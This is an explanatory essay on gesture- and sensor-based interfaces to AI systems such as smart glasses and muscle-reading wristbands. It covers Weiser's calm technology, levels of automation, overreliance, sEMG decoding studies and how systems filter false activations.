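# Human-AI Interfaces Built on Gesture and the Senses, and the Risk of Losing Control When They Disappear

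## What a human-AI interface is and what it means for one to disappear

A human-AI interface is everything a person uses to make a request of an AI system and learn what the system did in response. For decades, these interfaces consisted mostly of a keyboard, a mouse and a screen. People now also direct AI systems with hand movements, speech, gaze and the electrical activity of their muscles, and they receive the results as sounds, vibrations and images overlaid on their surroundings. Each of these channels is called a modality, and an interface that uses two or more of them for input or output is multimodal.

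Smart glasses put many modalities into one object. Gao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, describe frames that carry cameras, microphones, motion sensors and eye trackers, and that give feedback by picture, sound or touch. Suppose that someone wearing such a pair visits a friend, likes the desk lamp, points at it and says "buy me one of those". What follows is a loop:

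1. The wearer acts. She points and speaks.
2. Sensors read the act. The camera records her hand and the lamp, and the microphone records her words and whatever else is audible in the room.
3. A model infers a request. It has to work out which object she means, which product on sale matches it, and whether she was addressing the glasses at all. If she was only talking to her friend, an order would be a false activation: a command the system carries out although the person did not intend one.
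4. The system acts. It picks a seller and places the order.
5. A display reports. She gets a line of text on the lens, a spoken sentence or a chime. Any display from which a person follows what an automated system is doing is a dashboard, whether she sees it, hears it or feels it.
6. The wearer checks and corrects. She notices that the order is for the floor lamp from the same range and cancels it. The cancellation is a new act, so the loop starts again.

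A mistake can happen at any of the first five steps. If the system doesn't catch it, the wearer has to, and she can't cancel the order if she doesn't know about it.

Simple versions of this are already on sale. Rolfe's *Alipay and Rokid unveil AR glasses with voice-activated in-store payments* describes Rokid glasses that connect to the Chinese payment service Alipay. The shopper says "Rokid, pay 10 RMB", the glasses scan the merchant's QR code, the lens shows the transaction, and a spoken confirmation completes it. According to FStech's *Alipay integrates payment option in AR glasses*, the same payment by phone takes 20 to 30 seconds, and Alipay sees the glasses as a step towards a seamless "look-to-pay", perhaps with gestures later. A January 2026 company release, AAP's *Rokid and Ant International Announce Integration of Smart Glasses Payment Capability*, also mentions biometric authentication.

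The Rokid shopper still names the amount and can read it before confirming. An AI agent, software that carries out tasks on a person's behalf, can take over more of these steps. Shanklin (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses*, gives the example of having the assistant book a flight while the wearer is out jogging. A jogger has little attention to spare for the flight's date, airport, fare and refund rule. Some glasses also have no screen to show these details. According to market figures cited by Gao and colleagues, shipments of glasses without displays rose by 210% from 2023 to 2024.

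The worry is that as these interfaces get smoother and harder to notice, people will rely too much on the machine and lose control of it. The people who first proposed making computers disappear expected roughly the opposite.

### Weiser's disappearing computer

Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto (PARC), coined the term "ubiquitous computing" in 1988 for a future of many small computers inside everyday objects. In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), he wrote that the most profound technologies "are those that disappear". His model was writing, because people take in a street sign without noticing that they are reading. Once people learn something well enough, they stop being aware of it. Disappearance in this sense is psychological, and the sign itself stays visible.

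The same essay also describes hardware that is physically hidden. Around 1900 a factory might run all its machines from one engine, through shafts and pulleys. The car manual Weiser consulted listed 22 motors and 25 solenoids, which drivers have no reason to think about. He expected hundreds of computers per room, most of them "invisible in fact as well as in metaphor". Either kind of disappearance can happen without the other. People stop noticing a pencil as they write with it, even though it is in plain sight, but they keep thinking about a hidden thermostat that holds the bedroom at 28 degrees.

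Weiser more or less anticipated the lamp example. In his essay, a shopper wants the name of the designer of a suit she liked last week, and the computers around her can find it because they recorded which suit she looked at for a long time. He saw that the same records could allow more surveillance than past totalitarian states had achieved, and he hoped cryptography would protect against it. He wrote much less about what happens when the computers identify the wrong suit.

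Weiser did not want a machine that shops for its owner, though. "A good tool is an invisible tool," he wrote in *The World is Not a Desktop* (Weiser, 1993), and one of his examples was eyeglasses, whose wearer looks at the world and forgets the lenses. He thought a computer that he had to talk to or command drew too much attention to itself. Voice-controlled glasses fail by that standard. In the slides for *Building Invisible Interfaces*, Weiser (1994) added that idealizing the computer as an assistant "misplaces trust".

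Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, described ubiquitous computing and interface agents as "one and the same" in a passage from *Being Digital* (1995) reproduced in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database. In *Open House* (1996), Weiser recalled arguing with him on a stage where an actor dressed as a butler represented the intelligent agents of the future. Weiser described what was coming with the words "invisible", "calm" and "connection". Today's smart glasses fit Negroponte's view because they are small wearable computers with an agent inside. Weiser's own 1991 essay also fits it, since it describes appointment diaries that write themselves.

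Weiser explained what he meant by "calm" most clearly in a 1996 essay with Brown, *The Coming Age of Calm Technology*. The essay starts from the periphery of attention, which is what people are attuned to without attending to it. A driver, for example, does not listen to the engine but notices at once when it sounds odd. Calm technology moves easily from the periphery to the centre of attention and back. This lets people keep track of more things than they could attend to directly, and take control of a thing by bringing it to the centre. Weiser and Brown wanted people to stay "serene and in control", and insisted that the individual, rather than the surroundings, should decide what moves to the centre.

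Their best-known example is the Dangling String, by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko. It is an eight-foot piece of plastic hanging from a small motor that twitches with every bit of data on a nearby network cable. The string whirls noisily when the network is busy and twitches every few seconds when it is quiet. People in the surrounding offices can sense the state of the network at the edge of their attention, without reading anything.

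Traffic directly moves the string, and a fault directly changes the engine's sound, but a shopping agent's report has no such direct link to its errors. When the glasses order the wrong lamp, the model that made the mistake also produces the report, so unless something else detects the error, the wearer hears the same chime as for the right lamp. Weiser and Brown's way of regaining control needs a signal that changes when something goes wrong, and an AI system that doesn't detect its own error may not provide one.

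### Doing it yourself or handing it over

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) is the transcript of a debate, held at two conferences that year, over how much a user should hand over to software. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, had coined "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which the user points at visible objects, every action is quick, small and reversible, and the screen responds within 100 milliseconds. In his FilmFinder, thousands of films appear as dots, and the user moves sliders for length or year until a few titles remain. His central argument was that people can take responsibility for an outcome when they can see the options and predict what their actions will do.

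Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, argued that this could not scale. Computers now gave access to a huge, disordered and constantly changing network, most new users had no training, and the number of things to keep track of kept growing, so at some point people would have to delegate. Her software agents learn a user's preferences, take initiative, and keep running while the user does something else. In Kasbah, a marketplace her group had tested with 200 people, a user could tell an agent to sell a CD within two months, asking $12 at first and accepting no less than $9, and the agent would negotiate the sale. Maes said better controls would not remove the need to delegate, just as she would not repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for the job.

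Shneiderman would give the woman with the glasses a display of lamps and a price slider, and nothing would happen until she chose a lamp. Maes would let her set a limit and continue her visit.

Part of the disagreement was about how much harm a mistake would do. When someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes said that she had worked on problems where errors do little harm, such as a badly chosen web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. Shopping falls in between, since a shop will usually take back a lamp but an airline may not refund a ticket.

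In the printed version, Shneiderman added a story about a colleague who photographed one debate with Shneiderman's autofocus camera. Almost every picture was unusable because the camera focused on whatever was in the middle of the frame, which was the poster behind the speakers. Nobody knew until Shneiderman went through the slides. He put some of the blame on himself for not explaining the camera, some on the colleague who used it, and perhaps some on the manufacturer for a design that gave no proper feedback. The autofocus worked as its makers intended, but the colleague had no way to tell that it was focusing on the wrong thing.

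By the end, Maes and Shneiderman had moved closer. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software "below the table" as long as what the user sees stays predictable. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in *Automation*, trace today's mixed-initiative interfaces, in which person and software can each take the lead, to this compromise. The compromise left unclear whether users must be in control or only feel that they are. Maes required that users never *feel* out of control, and Shneiderman also spoke of the feeling of being in control, but a user can have that feeling while the agent buys the wrong lamp.

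### Three things that "seamless" can mean

Alipay calls look-to-pay "seamless", a word Weiser used approvingly in 1991. Three years later he listed it among misleading concepts and asked for "beautiful seams" instead, an idea that designers later developed as seamful design. "Seamless" is ambiguous because it covers at least three separate changes.

Sometimes disappearing means that no device is visible. The wearer buys the lamp without taking out a phone. She may lose the screen where she would have read the order, although the Rokid glasses make the phone unnecessary and still show the transaction.

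Sometimes disappearing means that the user takes no deliberate step. In the PARC experiments that Weiser described, doors opened for people who wore the right badge. The glasses would do the equivalent if they ordered the lamp because the wearer had gazed at it long enough. Without a step such as a spoken command or a button press, nothing separates a request from ordinary behaviour, and the person has no moment to reconsider.

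Disappearing can also mean that no visible boundary separates the person's action from the machine's. Hornbæk and colleagues give power steering as an example of a machine that amplifies what a person does. The driver can see the wheel and turns it on purpose, but she can't tell how much of the turning was hers. Similarly, the lamp buyer said "one of those" and the model picked a brand and a size, but afterwards she may think she chose them.

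An invisible interface is one that the user stops noticing, either because it has no separate screen or control or because it requires no deliberate step. Evidence about one kind does not necessarily apply to another. Studies of where drivers look and what a sound or vibration can convey are relevant to removing the screen, while studies of false activations and confirmation steps are relevant to removing the deliberate step. An invisible interface can also blur the boundary between the person's actions and the machine's. Relevant research covers shared control, in which commands from person and machine combine into one action, and the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing an event through one's own action.

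### Levels of automation, and relying too much or too little

How much the machine decides is a separate question from how visible it is. Hornbæk and colleagues set out a widely used ten-level scale, which the lamp can illustrate.

| Level | What the computer does | What happens with the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The wearer searches and orders by herself |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The glasses list every similar lamp |
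| 3 | Narrows the options | They list a handful |
| 4 | Suggests one option | They show one lamp, and she orders it herself |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | They order that lamp when she says yes |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | They order it after ten seconds unless she says no |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | They order it and report the purchase |
| 8 | Informs the person only if asked | She hears of the order if she asks |
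| 9 | Informs the person only if it decides to | She may never hear of it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | They buy what the software selects, whatever she says |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is easy to overlook, but it means that a distracted wearer who says nothing will buy a lamp she would not have bought at level 5.

One system can also sit at several levels at once, because designers can automate gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting to different degrees. Glasses might identify the lamp with no human involvement but still ask before paying, so the wearer approves the purchase of an item the model has already selected. The level a system was designed for can also differ from how it is used. If someone says "yes" every time without looking, a level 5 system operates at something close to level 7. As the machine does more, more depends on the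 remaining checks, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge counted among the "ironies of automation".

Overreliance means following a machine's advice or action when it is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting it when it is right, as when the wearer distrusts a correct match, searches by hand and ends up with a worse lamp. In the debate, Shneiderman warned of a more serious case, in which operators who can't predict an automatic system switch it off in an emergency although it might have helped. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. A person can eliminate overreliance by refusing all advice, so a drop in overreliance alone doesn't show that a design is better.

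Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output too much weight, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, as when the glasses propose the floor lamp and she says yes with the desk lamp right in front of her. In an error of omission, she misses something because the machine failed to flag it. For example, the plug doesn't fit her sockets, but the glasses give no warning, so she assumes the lamp will work. A single wrong acceptance doesn't prove bias, since she may have had no way of knowing better, or a good reason not to spend ten minutes checking a cheap lamp.

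Relying too much on a system is also different from losing control of it. A wearer who could cancel the order with one word, but doesn't because she assumes it is right, is relying too much on a system she still controls. If she spots the mistake at once but the glasses have no way to cancel the order for the floor lamp, she has lost control even though she judged the system correctly.

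## How hand movements are sensed and turned into commands

To cancel the order for the floor lamp, the wearer has to make a gesture that a sensor picks up and a model reads correctly. Suppose that gesture is a pinch of thumb and index finger. Nerve signals make muscles in her forearm contract, tendons slide through the wrist, the fingers move, and the fingertips meet. Gesture recognition means turning sensed body movement or muscle activity into commands. It can start from any step of the pinch, and the step it starts from largely determines how it fails.

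### What each sensor measures and where it fails

A camera records the hand from outside, so it loses the hand when the hand leaves the frame, goes into a pocket or passes behind a coffee cup. Poor light also makes tracking harder. *TouchFusion* (Whitmire, Strasnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a "last-millimeter problem" in which hand tracking from glasses often misplaces a fingertip by centimetres, making it too imprecise to tell whether a finger is resting on a table or hovering above it. Users then exaggerate their movements so that the camera registers them.

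Motion sensors work in the dark and inside a pocket. An inertial measurement unit, a chip found in smartwatches, combines an accelerometer with a gyroscope, which measures rotation, and often a magnetometer, which measures the magnetic field. The one in the TouchFusion wristband draws less than 3 milliwatts. These units detect the jolt of a tap well, but a finger lifting off gently produces little signal, and the force of a steady grip produces almost none because nothing is accelerating.

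Surface electromyography (sEMG) records the electrical activity of muscles through electrodes on the skin. The signal grows with force, so it can register a squeeze without visible movement, and it doesn't depend on light or a clear view. However, the signal is tiny, and each electrode picks up several muscles at once. It also changes with sweat, arm posture and the exact position of the band. The wrist, where people most prefer to wear devices, contains less muscle than the forearm and a lot of tendon, which doesn't produce this signal.

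*A Comparative Study of EMG- and IMU-based Gesture Recognition* (Baghernezhad and colleagues, 2025) compared muscle signals (EMG) with motion signals (IMU). Each of the 12 participants wore eight units on the wrist and forearm, with both types of sensor in every unit, and held 17 static gestures for two seconds at a time. With the same simple classifier, muscle signals gave 76% accuracy and motion signals 88%, compared with about 6% for guessing. With only the four wrist units, accuracy fell to 63% for muscle signals and 83% for motion signals.

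Motion sensors probably did best even on gestures that involve holding still because an accelerometer also registers gravity, so it can detect the slight tilt when a muscle bulges or a tendon shifts underneath it. The result may not hold outside the laboratory. The classifier trained on three repetitions of each gesture and was tested on the fourth from the same person, with the arm in the same position. Walking adds a lot of acceleration unrelated to the fingers. The magnetometer did about as well as the accelerometer, but this assumes that nothing nearby disturbed the magnetic field.

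An ultrasound transducer sends sound pulses into the wrist, and the echoes show how muscles and tendons move. *MIT's ultrasound wristband tracks every finger movement* (Popa, June 2026) describes a device from Xuanhe Zhao's group at MIT that follows 22 degrees of freedom, the separate ways in which the hand's joints can bend or turn. The group demonstrated all 26 letters of American Sign Language and used the band to control a robotic hand. This tracking conveys more than a short list of gestures because the robot can copy positions that nobody has named. The delay was 120 milliseconds, slightly more than the 100 that Shneiderman allowed for direct manipulation. Ultrasound passes poorly from air into tissue, so the transducer needs good contact with the skin.

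Electrical impedance sensing detects touch most directly. In TouchFusion, two electrodes send a weak high-frequency signal into the wrist, and others measure the resulting electric field across the skin. Putting a finger on the bare palm changes the signal's path for as long as the touch lasts. Touching a wooden table doesn't have as clear an effect, because wood doesn't conduct. The module also draws up to 972 milliwatts, nearly seven times as much as the band's sEMG electronics.

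Because these weaknesses differ, Whitmire and colleagues at Meta put several sensors into one band. They added infrared sensors, some to measure how far the wrist bends and others to measure the distance to nearby surfaces. The wearer can use a desk or a palm somewhat like a trackpad. The team collected data from 100 people, and in one test that required the system to track when a touch began and ended, the median success rate was 97%. The band is a research prototype, and the team did not try to reduce its size or power use to the level of a commercial product.

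Touching a surface also helps the wearer, who feels the contact and so knows she has done something even if she isn't looking. Whitmire and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people typed and moved objects better on a physical surface than in mid-air.

### From muscle to command

*A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes an sEMG wristband that Kaifosh, Reardon and a large team at Meta's Reality Labs built to turn muscle signals into commands. The wristband works on people whose data was not used to train it, while earlier sEMG devices worked poorly on new users.

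A single nerve cell drives a group of muscle fibres, and together they form a motor unit. Each time the unit fires, it produces a short electrical pulse. The signal at the skin is the sum of many such pulses from many units. The wristband has 48 dry, gold-plated electrodes, which form 16 channels plus shielding and grounding. Each channel takes 2,000 readings a second, for a total of 32,000. The band goes on in a few seconds and needs no gel.

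The gesture decoder detects nine events: the index or middle finger pressing against the thumb, either finger releasing it, a thumb tap, and thumb swipes in four directions. To train it, the team needed recordings with each gesture labeled at the moment it happened. Participants followed timed prompts on a screen, but people react late, and by varying amounts. If a label is a fifth of a second off, the network learns from the wrong part of the signal.

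The team therefore estimated the real times from the recordings. They assumed that the features of the signal over time, $x(t)$, are a sum of standard shapes plus noise:

$$x(t) = \sum_k \phi_k(t - t_k) + n(t)$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the typical shape of the signal for the gesture, $t_k$ is the time when the person made it, and $n(t)$ is the noise. The model sums the shapes because people often start one gesture before the signal from the last has died away. Neither the shapes nor the times are known at the start. The algorithm estimates the shapes using the prompt times, finds the times when those shapes best fit the recording, re-estimates the shapes from the new times, and repeats until the times stop changing. Each person and each placement of the band gets its own set of shapes.

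The team then moved every label 100 milliseconds later. This gave the network more signal to use for each prediction, so some of the accuracy came from responding later.

When someone uses the finished decoder, the signal passes through these stages:

1. A filter removes everything below 40 hertz, where much of the disturbance from arm movement lies, and a mathematical squeeze limits the effect of extreme readings.
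2. A convolution layer slides hundreds of small filters along the signal. Each covers all 16 channels and about 10 milliseconds, and responds to a particular pattern. After training, many of the filters resembled the pulses of motor units. This layer also reduces the rate from 2,000 steps a second to 200.
3. Three recurrent layers carry information forward from one step to the next, so the network can interpret the present moment in the light of what came just before.
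4. A final layer gives a probability for each of the nine events, 200 times a second.
5. Simple rules turn the probabilities into commands. An event counts when its probability rises above 0.5. If two come within 50 milliseconds of each other, the system generally drops the second. A release counts only after the matching press.

The 0.5 threshold in the last step is a design choice. Lowering it would catch more real gestures but also let through more false activations.

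The wristband has two other decoders. One estimates how fast the wrist is bending, and the team trained it using motion-capture recordings of 162 people's wrists. The other transcribes handwriting by people holding their fingers as if around a pen. Training the handwriting decoder didn't require the alignment procedure, because the method only needs the right letters in the right order.

### Why a model of one wrist fails on another

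The team first trained a separate model for each of 100 people who had recorded at least five sessions, then tested each model on a session it had not trained on. The study's preprint, *A generic noninvasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (CTRL-labs at Reality Labs, 2024), reports a median error of 50.6% after two training sessions and 26.5% after four. When the team tested the models on other people, the error after four training sessions was 77.7%, and adding more data from the original person barely reduced it.

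Wrists differ in size and muscle layout, people make the same gesture in different ways, and the band sits a little differently each time. As a result, two people's signals for the same gesture can differ as much as the signals for two different gestures. The team looked for a few types of people, which might have made a handful of models enough, but found none. They also found nobody whose model worked well for everyone else.

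The solution was to train one model on data from many people, up to 4,800 for the gestures and 6,527 for handwriting. With that many people in the data, the network has to rely on what a gesture has in common across them. Kaifosh and Reardon partly observed this in the gesture network, where activity in each successive recurrent layer depended more on the gesture and less on who wore the band and where it sat.

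They also measured how the error falls as the number of people grows. For the nine gestures, the fitted curve is

$$\text{error in \%} = 3.5 + 11.4\,N^{-0.34} + 1.8\,D^{-0.17}$$

where $N$ is the number of people in the training data, in hundreds, and $D$ is the size of the network, in millions of parameters. The larger network had 6.5 million parameters, which makes the last term about 1.3. With 40 people, $N$ is 0.4, the middle term is 15.6 and the error comes to 20.4%. With 4,800 people, $N$ is 48, the middle term drops to 3.1 and the error to 7.9%.

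Each doubling of the number of people removes only about a fifth of the middle term. If the curve held that far, lowering the error rate from 7.9% to 6% with the same network would take roughly 77,000 people, and no number of people would bring it below 4.8%. This is one reason to expect that gesture commands will still need a way to notice and undo mistakes.

The percentage also makes the network look more accurate than it is, because it counts only one kind of error, mistaking one gesture for another. It leaves out gestures the network missed and gestures it reported when nobody had made one. The figures for the one-person models did include missed gestures, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

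### How well it works in live use

The live tests were small. The participants had not used an sEMG decoder on the task before, and they did one practice round and two that counted. All results below are medians.

| Task | People | With the wristband | With something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a figure across a grid with gestures | 24 | 0.88 gestures per second | 1.45 with a game controller |
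| Writing short phrases | 20 | 20.9 words per minute | 25.1 writing with a finger on a touch surface; 36 on a phone keyboard |
| Moving a cursor to a target | 17 | 1.51 seconds | 0.96 when cameras tracked the wrist; 0.68 with a trackpad |

Everyone completed every trial, but the ordinary devices were faster each time. When cameras tracked the wrist in the cursor task, people made the same movement without muscle decoding and took 0.96 seconds. About a third of a second of the gap between muscle decoding and the trackpad therefore seems to come from steering with the wrist itself, and about half a second from decoding the muscle signals. This split is rough because the camera group was a different set of 162 people and the trackpad users had already done 150 trials of the task.

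The writing speed calls for more caution. The 20.9 figure is the median from the better of two rounds, and the other median was 18.0. Around 80% of participants needed coaching, mostly because they wrote slowly and carefully, which the decoder handled badly. Participants also had an ordinary keyboard for deleting mistakes and submitting each phrase. The phone figure comes from an earlier study of 37,000 people using a device they already knew.

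Kaifosh and Reardon accept that the wristband is slower and argue that it is meant for situations where a trackpad or controller isn't practical. That argument seems fair for someone walking with a bag in one hand, but it is weaker for someone at a desk.

In the gesture task, the first gesture the system detected was correct about 92% of the time. A full trial needed at least 13 gestures, so if errors were independent, only about a third of trials would have no errors. Participants still finished because they could see when a misread swipe moved the figure the wrong way, and swipe it back. In the cursor task, the decoder estimates speed and adds it up to get a position, so small errors accumulate and the cursor drifts. The team told participants to flick their wrist when they noticed drift, which usually fixed it. In both tasks, participants could correct the system only because the screen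 immediately showed them the effect of every command. Glasses without a display would have to provide that information in some other way.

### Which gestures the system mixes up

Unlike an average of 92%, a confusion matrix shows which errors occur. It is a table with a row for each gesture the task called for and a column for each gesture the system detected. Correct detections lie on the diagonal, and every other cell shows how often the system mistook one particular gesture for another. In the Reality Labs test, the diagonal ranged from 89% for holding the index finger against the thumb to 95% for a swipe to the right. The system mistook an index hold for a middle-finger hold 5.7% of the time and made the opposite mistake 2.6% of the time. It read 4.1% of left swipes as taps.

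This matters when a designer assigns commands to gestures. If an index hold meant "buy" and a middle hold meant "cancel", about one in 38 attempts to cancel would buy something, compared with one in 200 if a right swipe meant "buy". Opposite commands should be assigned to gestures that the system rarely confuses, and only the full matrix shows which those are.

Some of the errors occurred because participants occasionally made the wrong gesture. Participants using the game controller also produced mix-ups, even though it doesn't read muscle signals. The task always called for a gesture, so the matrix has no row for "no gesture" and can't show how often the band would issue a command during other activities, such as washing dishes.

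About a third of the gesture recordings used for training consisted of other activity, such as snapping fingers or typing, so that the network could learn to ignore it. But the live tests didn't measure how well this works over a normal day.

### What personal calibration adds

Further training can still adapt a general model to its user. Kaifosh and Reardon tested this with handwriting by taking a model trained on about 6,400 people and training it further for each of 40 new people, using up to 20 minutes of that person's own data. The median error across the group fell by 16%, while the median of each person's relative improvement was about 8%. Results improved for 88% of people, and the gains were largest for those for whom the general model had worked badly.

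A small amount of personal data can greatly improve a weak general model. For a model trained on 25 people, 20 minutes of data from the user improved performance as much as 14,000 additional minutes from other people. But the gain applies only to that user. Using one person's adapted model on another person usually increased the error, by about 9%, so people who share a wristband would each need their own profile.

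Calibration may matter most for people whose muscles work differently. The training data came from able-bodied participants, and Kaifosh and Reardon say it is unclear how well the general models will work for people with motor disabilities. They suggest that such users might benefit from controls that need very little muscle activity, because the band can detect what appear to be single motor units. This sensitivity would also let anyone give a command with a movement too slight for others to notice. The device would then be out of sight and the deliberate step nearly gone, although the wearer would still have to intend the command.

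### Newer devices, and what people can buy

Two 2026 studies from Dalian University of Technology in China address problems that the Reality Labs tests left open. One problem is wrist rotation. The muscles that turn the wrist lie close to those that move the fingers, so turning the hand while gripping something changes the signal and can make one gesture look like another. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Multimodal Human–Machine Interface for Integrated Hand Intentions Decoding in Dynamic Teleoperation*, combined a 64-channel armband with motion sensors on the forearm and the back of the hand. The difference between the two sensors' readings gives the wrist angle, which the network uses to discount the part of the muscle signal that comes from turning. The system recognised grasping gestures with over 97% accuracy while the wrist and forearm moved freely. It also tracked grip force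 closely, which cameras generally can't do. The system is meant for operating a robot at a distance, and the user has to wear a sensor on the hand as well as equipment on the arm.

In the other study, *Data-Centric Neuromotor Interfaces for Portable Human-Machine Interaction*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to replace large models with better signals. They placed 64 electrodes over specific forearm muscles of 15 people, using adhesive pads and conductive paste. Their model had only 2,210 parameters, with one weight per electrode and one constant for each of 34 gestures. It reached 94.36% accuracy on many more gestures than the Reality Labs network handles with 6.5 million parameters. But the team trained and tested it separately for each person, who first had to complete 11 sessions of about five minutes each. The clean signal removed the need for a large network but not for calibration,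 and few people will put paste on their arm for everyday use.

Companies sold muscle-sensing bands well before these studies. The Myo armband, now discontinued, had eight channels at 200 readings a second, a rate that can only capture frequencies up to 100 hertz. Most of the energy in an sEMG signal lies between 20 and 500 hertz, so much of the signal was lost. In September 2025 Meta began selling its own sEMG wristband, the Neural Band, together with its Ray-Ban Display glasses. Kaifosh and Reardon tested a research device in a laboratory, with a supervisor in the room. Their results are good evidence that the method works on people it wasn't trained on, but they don't measure how often the Neural Band misreads people in everyday use, such as on a crowded bus.

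Silent speech input is further from commercial release. Schenck (2026), in *These muscle-reading wearables let you use voice input without speaking a word*, describes glasses from the startup Subvocal that send a radio signal into the head. Movements of the mouth muscles alter the signal, and software turns the changes into text. The user has to move her tongue and jaw but can keep her mouth closed. The idea is based on AlterEgo, an earlier MIT Media Lab project that measured muscle impulses with electrodes instead. In November 2026, customers could reserve the Subvocal glasses by paying 199 dollars towards an early price of 499, with delivery expected in the first quarter of 2027.

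The company promises that new users will need little calibration. Schenck found its demonstration video impressive but advised trying the glasses before getting too excited. The article reports no error rate and no trial with ordinary users, so there is no figure yet to compare with the wristband's 20.9 words per minute. People who silently mouth words while proofreading, whom Schenck suggests as ideal customers, may also be the most likely to enter text by accident.

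## How a system tells a command from an ordinary movement

Sensors that are always on pick up ordinary movements as well as commands, so someone mouthing words can enter text by accident. A mouse moves the cursor only while a hand is on it, so the computer never has to interpret anything else the hand does. A wristband also detects its wearer scratching her nose, and the software has to distinguish that movement from a command.

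When a system mistakes an ordinary movement for a command, researchers call it the Midas touch problem, after the king who turned everything he touched to gold. *EyeTAP* (2020) follows Robert Jacob's account of the problem in eye control. People move their eyes to see, so if looking at something also activates it, they trigger commands just by looking around. *The Midas Touch in Gaze vs. Hand Pointing* (2026) reports that errors with gaze were almost all slips, which it attributes to unclear intent, while errors with the hand were mostly misses. However, the study simulated the eye movements, so the result still needs testing with real ones.

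Hand gestures can cause the same trouble. The Nest Protect smoke alarm let people silence it by waving an arm. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014), the recall covered about 440,000 alarms because activity nearby during a fire could keep them from sounding immediately. Nest's chief executive said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Citing safety fears, Nest will halt sales of its Protect smoke alarm* that the company had noticed the danger in its own laboratory tests. The company knew of no injuries, and it repaired the alarms with a software update that switched off the wave gesture.

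### Why a tiny error rate produces many errors

Suppose a wristband checks for a gesture 10 times a second, 16 hours a day. That makes 10 × 3,600 × 16 = 576,000 decisions. If it wrongly detects a gesture in only 0.01% of them, it fires by mistake about 58 times a day. Suppose also that the wearer makes 100 deliberate gestures and the band detects 93% of them, close to the rate in the Reality Labs test. The share of activations that she meant is then

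$$\frac{93}{93 + 57.6} \approx 0.62$$

More than a third of the band's activations are accidents, even though it is right 99.99% of the time when the wearer isn't giving a command, because she spends far more of the day not giving commands than giving them. Getting below one false activation a day would require an error rate under 0.0002%. The confusion matrix from Kaifosh and Reardon doesn't measure this error rate, because every trial in the test calls for a gesture.

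Now suppose the band acts only if it detects a second gesture within two seconds of the first. It makes 20 decisions in that time, so the chance of a false second gesture is about 20 × 0.01%, or 0.2%. If 0.2% of the 58 daily false alarms trigger a command, that is about one every nine days. But the band also has to detect both gestures when the user does intend a command, and 0.93 × 0.93 is about 0.86, so about 86 of 100 intended commands succeed instead of 93.

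The two-gesture rule prevents fewer accidents than it would if errors were independent. Real errors cluster, because whatever causes one usually lasts longer than a tenth of a second. Someone scrubbing a pan, for example, repeats the same motion for minutes. If half of all false alarms had another close behind them, the rule would let through 29 accidents a day. Misses also cluster, because a band that has slipped stays out of place.

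*SonarWatch* (2024) describes a smartwatch that recognises gestures by ultrasound and motion. Its developers recorded 103 false touches while users were raising a hand, so they made the watch wait until three consecutive readings agreed. If the errors had been rare and independent, this should have removed nearly all the false touches, but it removed only 42. Some of the rest occurred because some users' hands touched the microphone as they raised their wrists, which a longer wait can't fix.

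Freeman, Jota and colleagues (2015), in *A Dataset of Naturally Occurring, Whole-Body Background Activity to Reduce Gesture Conflicts*, measured how often ordinary movement triggers gesture-recognition software. They used depth cameras to record 13 groups of four people, mostly friends, for an hour each in a mock living room with snacks, a television and a single game controller to share. The team's software distinguished a swipe, a point, a wave and an air tap with 99% accuracy on test recordings, but it produced 73,729 false positives over 52 person-hours of ordinary behaviour. The team reported this as one every 5.1 seconds per person, although dividing the hours by the count gives one every 2.5 seconds.

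Many of these errors happened because the cameras lost track of people slumped on a sofa, and newer cameras should do better. Better tracking won't help with the others, because reaching for a drink looks like pointing and scratching looks like waving. So the team kept the software and changed the gestures. Adding a short pause before a swipe cut false swipes by a factor of 15, and the four new gestures together cut false positives by a factor of 5.5, which still left more than 250 per person per hour.

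### What it costs to filter out accidents

The simplest filter is the detector's confidence threshold. Lowering it reduces missed gestures but increases false activations. *HandPad* (2026) describes a virtual-reality interface in which one hand taps and swipes on the palm of the other. Its touch detector at first missed a touch in 3.2% of test cases and reported a false one in 7.5%. Adjusting the threshold cut misses to 1.3% but raised false touches to 12.2%. The developers accepted the increase in total errors because a false touch usually came just before a real one, while a miss interrupted the user.

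Eddy, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *On-Demand Myoelectric Control Using Wake Gestures to Eliminate False Activations*, made the opposite choice. They argue that a person can simply repeat a missed gesture, whereas a false one can hang up a phone call, and the person then has to work out what happened and fix it. It seems right that the two teams chose differently, because HandPad's users already have their hands together and are about to touch something, while someone wearing an armband all day mostly isn't trying to control anything.

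In one experiment, 20 people wore a Myo armband while walking on a treadmill, writing, typing, using a phone and driving in a simulator. Ten times a second, the software classified their muscle signals as one of four gestures or rest. It had no category for other movements, so it had to label typing, for example, as one of these five. Without a filter, it would have detected a command more often than not during every activity except walking. Requiring higher confidence hardly helped, because the software's confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating commands from everyday movement.

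It helped to use a wake gesture, a distinctive movement that switches control on, much as "Hey Siri" does for speech. The gesture was a finger snap. Every 50 milliseconds, the software compared the last second of muscle activity with 20 snaps recorded earlier from the same person, allowing for small differences in timing. A close enough match switched control on or off, and a sound indicated to the wearer which had happened.

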